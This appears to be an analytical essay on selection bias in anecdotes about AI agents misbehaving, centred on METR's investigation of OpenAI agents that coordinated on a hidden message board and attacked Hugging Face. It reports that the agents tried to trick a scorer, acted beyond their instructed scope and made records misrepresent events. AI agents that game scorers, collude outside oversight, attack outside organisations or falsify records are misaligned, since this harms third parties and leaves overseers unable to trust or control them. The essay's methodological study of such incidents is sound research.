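Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The people who built the test estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a service for installing software, where they could see traces of each other's activity. Some agents used the service to leave messages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

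The share of agents that joined depends heavily on which agents are in the count.

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |
| About 1,200 agents that used the board | About 58% |
| All the agents launched, if there were at least 20,000 | 3.5% or less |

The last row is an estimate, because OpenAI redacted some quantities and the report gives the total only as tens of thousands. A headline could quote any of the three rows without giving a false number. The first row best measures how readily agents joined once they were part of the group, and the last is closer to the risk from launching one more agent.

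Selection also affected the investigation. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Almost any rate calculated from them would have been too high, because the search was for agents that had done something wrong. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board.

Even the larger set contains no agents that stayed away from the board. If at least 20,000 agents ran and 30% had impossible tasks, at least 6,000 were in the position that usually led agents to look for a way to cheat. At most a fifth of those could have been among the 1,200 agents on the main board. The others may have given up, run out of time or cheated in another way. A random sample of a few hundred would help show what an agent with an impossible task usually does.

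The investigators could also examine the agents' motives. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared infrastructure. METR adds that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

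The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings. They went on with the attack because they had read the paper that describes the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so submitting the string would have been enough to pass and the attack was useless for that purpose. This is better evidence for instrumental reasoning than anything in the ROME paper, because the agents' reasoning connects the attack to a goal and the attack makes sense only given their false belief.

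The designers chose tasks that consisted of breaking into software, gave some agents enough budget to run for days, and accidentally made many of the tasks impossible. The shared service was an incidental affordance. One OpenAI researcher also said the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. But the instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

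The message board may not have been a new discovery. Agents set up one board about five hours before the main one, and others had left messages for each other in June, before OpenAI wiped the service. According to OpenAI, its agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May. They could have carried the habit into the test, or each group could have found the idea again because it had the same opportunity. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the causes in training from its investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, work that could take weeks or months.

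The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied on AI agents to find patterns and pick out examples. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warns that the anecdotes may make the agents in the transcripts look more honest or better coordinated than they were. The counts are less exposed to this problem than the anecdotes, though some also depend on AI classifiers.

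### From a run to a citation

Researchers shared stories like these long before language models could use tools. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures by keeping the variants that score best.

In one account, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it. Ofria then made the test's inputs resemble normal conditions. The programs evolved to use their speed-boosting behaviour at random, only part of the time, so some passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards.

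The story is good evidence that evolution can find a way around a filter. It also involves a designer-supplied pressure, since hiding their speed would have given the programs no advantage without Ofria's test. But the collection can't show how often such things happen, however many cases it lists. Lehman and colleagues asked other researchers for surprising stories, which left out populations that did what their designers expected. That method is reasonable for their purpose, which was to show that such surprises exist and deserve study.

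The 2019 hide-and-seek experiment passed through more stages of selection. OpenAI chose a few games for its video from hundreds of millions. The paper described the strategies, Quanta Magazine interviewed the team about them, and by 2026 Dharna and colleagues had included the experiment in their collection of anecdotes. Box surfing was included at every stage, but the large fort that the team had hoped for and never saw was mentioned only in an appendix.

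A small filter at each stage can have a large effect, even if nobody lies or makes a mistake. Imagine that 100 teams look for a certain strategy and 10 find it. Eight of those 10 publish, but only nine of the other 90 do, because null results seem less interesting. Nearly half of the 17 published papers then report the strategy, although only a tenth of the teams found it. If journalists cover four of the positive papers and none of the others, the public hears only about successes.

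### Reasons to keep quiet

Surprises can also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues complain that researchers often treat them as bugs to fix and never write them up, so many stories survive only by word of mouth. Companies have stronger reasons to stay silent, because an incident can expose a security failure, reveal how a model was trained or damage the company's reputation. The Alibaba team volunteered its account in a paper mainly about performance, which led to a week of headlines about an AI going rogue. Another company might leave such an account out.

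METR worried about the same incentive. It writes that its investigators knew harsh treatment could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

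In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They suggested that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently serious incidents. This would reduce selection bias, because outside investigation would depend on an incident's severity rather than the developer's willingness. Another commenter wanted to honour an agent that had refused to take part. Refusals are easy to overlook because an agent that declines and returns to its task sets off no alarm.

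Some surprises go unnoticed. Alibaba's team learned of the violations because a firewall raised an alert, and the same agent could have done other unwanted things that no firewall would flag. METR found that the OpenAI agents had made the record misrepresent what happened in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, but METR notes that careful tampering would be harder to detect.

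Researchers have the most reason to publish surprises that are harmless and entertaining, such as a simulated seeker riding on a box, while companies have the most reason to withhold damaging ones. Published stories may therefore make clever, harmless behavior look more common than it is and damage look less common. These biases don't cancel out, and nobody can correct for either without knowing how many runs went unreported.

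### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI, meaning AI that covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It notes that the ape projects also produced striking stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or signing about the water and then about the bird.

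Herbert Terrace's team tried to answer this kind of question for another chimpanzee, Nim, by looking at everything he had signed. The team analysed more than 19,000 of his sign combinations in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979). Video recordings showed that most of his signing followed a teacher's prompt, which people who had heard only the best examples could not have known.

Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of research on scheming:

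- It relies too much on anecdotes.
- Many studies have no clear hypothesis or control condition.
- The theory behind the studies is often weak, so it is unclear what would count as scheming.
- Researchers often interpret their results too strongly, using words such as "wants" and "deceives" that assume a human-like mind.

All four criticisms apply to the ROME story. It is an anecdote with no control, "instrumental" has no clear meaning in it, and the press described an agent that had freed itself. The Hugging Face investigation is less open to the first criticism because it has counts and thousands of messages. It still lacks a control group, and its descriptions of excited, altruistic agents are open to the fourth criticism, although METR quotes or paraphrases the reasoning that many of these descriptions are based on.

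The usual reply is that one case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The Hugging Face incident, for example, refutes the claim that no AI agent would attack an outside organisation unless a person told it to, however many other agents behaved well. Someone defending the ROME story on LessWrong argued similarly that an ape buying a pair of shoes is as good evidence that apes can learn to use money as an ape buying a banana.

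The reply is correct, and it matters for safety because a rare behaviour can still do great harm. If people give an agent ten million tasks a day, something that happens once in a million tasks will happen about ten times a day. But the case has to be verified. Observers need to know that the ape handed over the coin as payment, and not just because its trainer had rewarded it for handing over coins. The evidence from the Hugging Face incident verifies what the agents did and, to a lesser degree, why they did it. With ROME, even the identity of the agent is in doubt. Refuting "never" also doesn't show where the strategy came from, since a genuine case can still depend on a prompt that suggested the idea.

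### Counting, null results and preregistration

The easiest remedy is to publish, with each anecdote, how many runs there were, how many contained the behaviour, how the team searched for it and how many runs it examined by hand. If a team can't read all its runs, a random sample is enough. METR took 30 agent transcripts at random and found that nine of the agents had received work that traced back to one leading coordinator. The true share is therefore very roughly a sixth to a half, an imprecise estimate but far more informative than nine examples chosen because they were interesting.

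Counts of cheating agents can mislead when agents influence each other. Suppose 5,000 agents work in 50 separate groups of 100, and each group has a 1 in 50 chance that one agent discovers a cheat and the rest copy it. On average, 2% of the agents cheat. But there is a 36% chance that none do, and in most other cases 100 or 200 do, with each 100 reflecting a single discovery. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise don't represent 700 independent decisions to attack it, so a report should count separate discoveries as well as participants.

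Null results also deserve publication, because they can support stronger conclusions about how often a behaviour occurs than one published surprise can. If a behaviour never appears in 5,000 independent runs, for example, its true rate is probably below about 1 in 1,700.

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, the number of runs and the way of counting before the experiment begins, and then reporting the result whatever it is. It stops researchers from searching their data for something striking and presenting it as the thing they were testing. Researchers can't preregister a surprise that nobody has imagined, but they can treat the first case as a clue, define the behaviour and look for it in fresh runs. For example, after seeing one pair of teams develop box surfing, they could announce that they will train 20 new pairs and count how many do the same. If none did, the true share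 of pairs that develop it would probably be below 14%.

Researchers could follow up the Hugging Face incident in the same way, with the control group that METR's investigation lacked. They could first announce what they will count as cheating, then give impossible tasks to agents working alone, agents that see a teammate's cheat accepted, and agents that see one rejected. If agents cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat than when working alone, they would be picking up the cheating from one another.

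The group that sees a rejected cheat would help show why agents copy. An agent that cheats purely as a means to an end would have good reason to copy an accepted cheat, which shows that cheating works, but should usually not copy a rejected one. If agents copied rejected cheats about as often as accepted ones, that would look more like imitation or habit than calculation, although some agents might reason that they could succeed where a teammate had failed.
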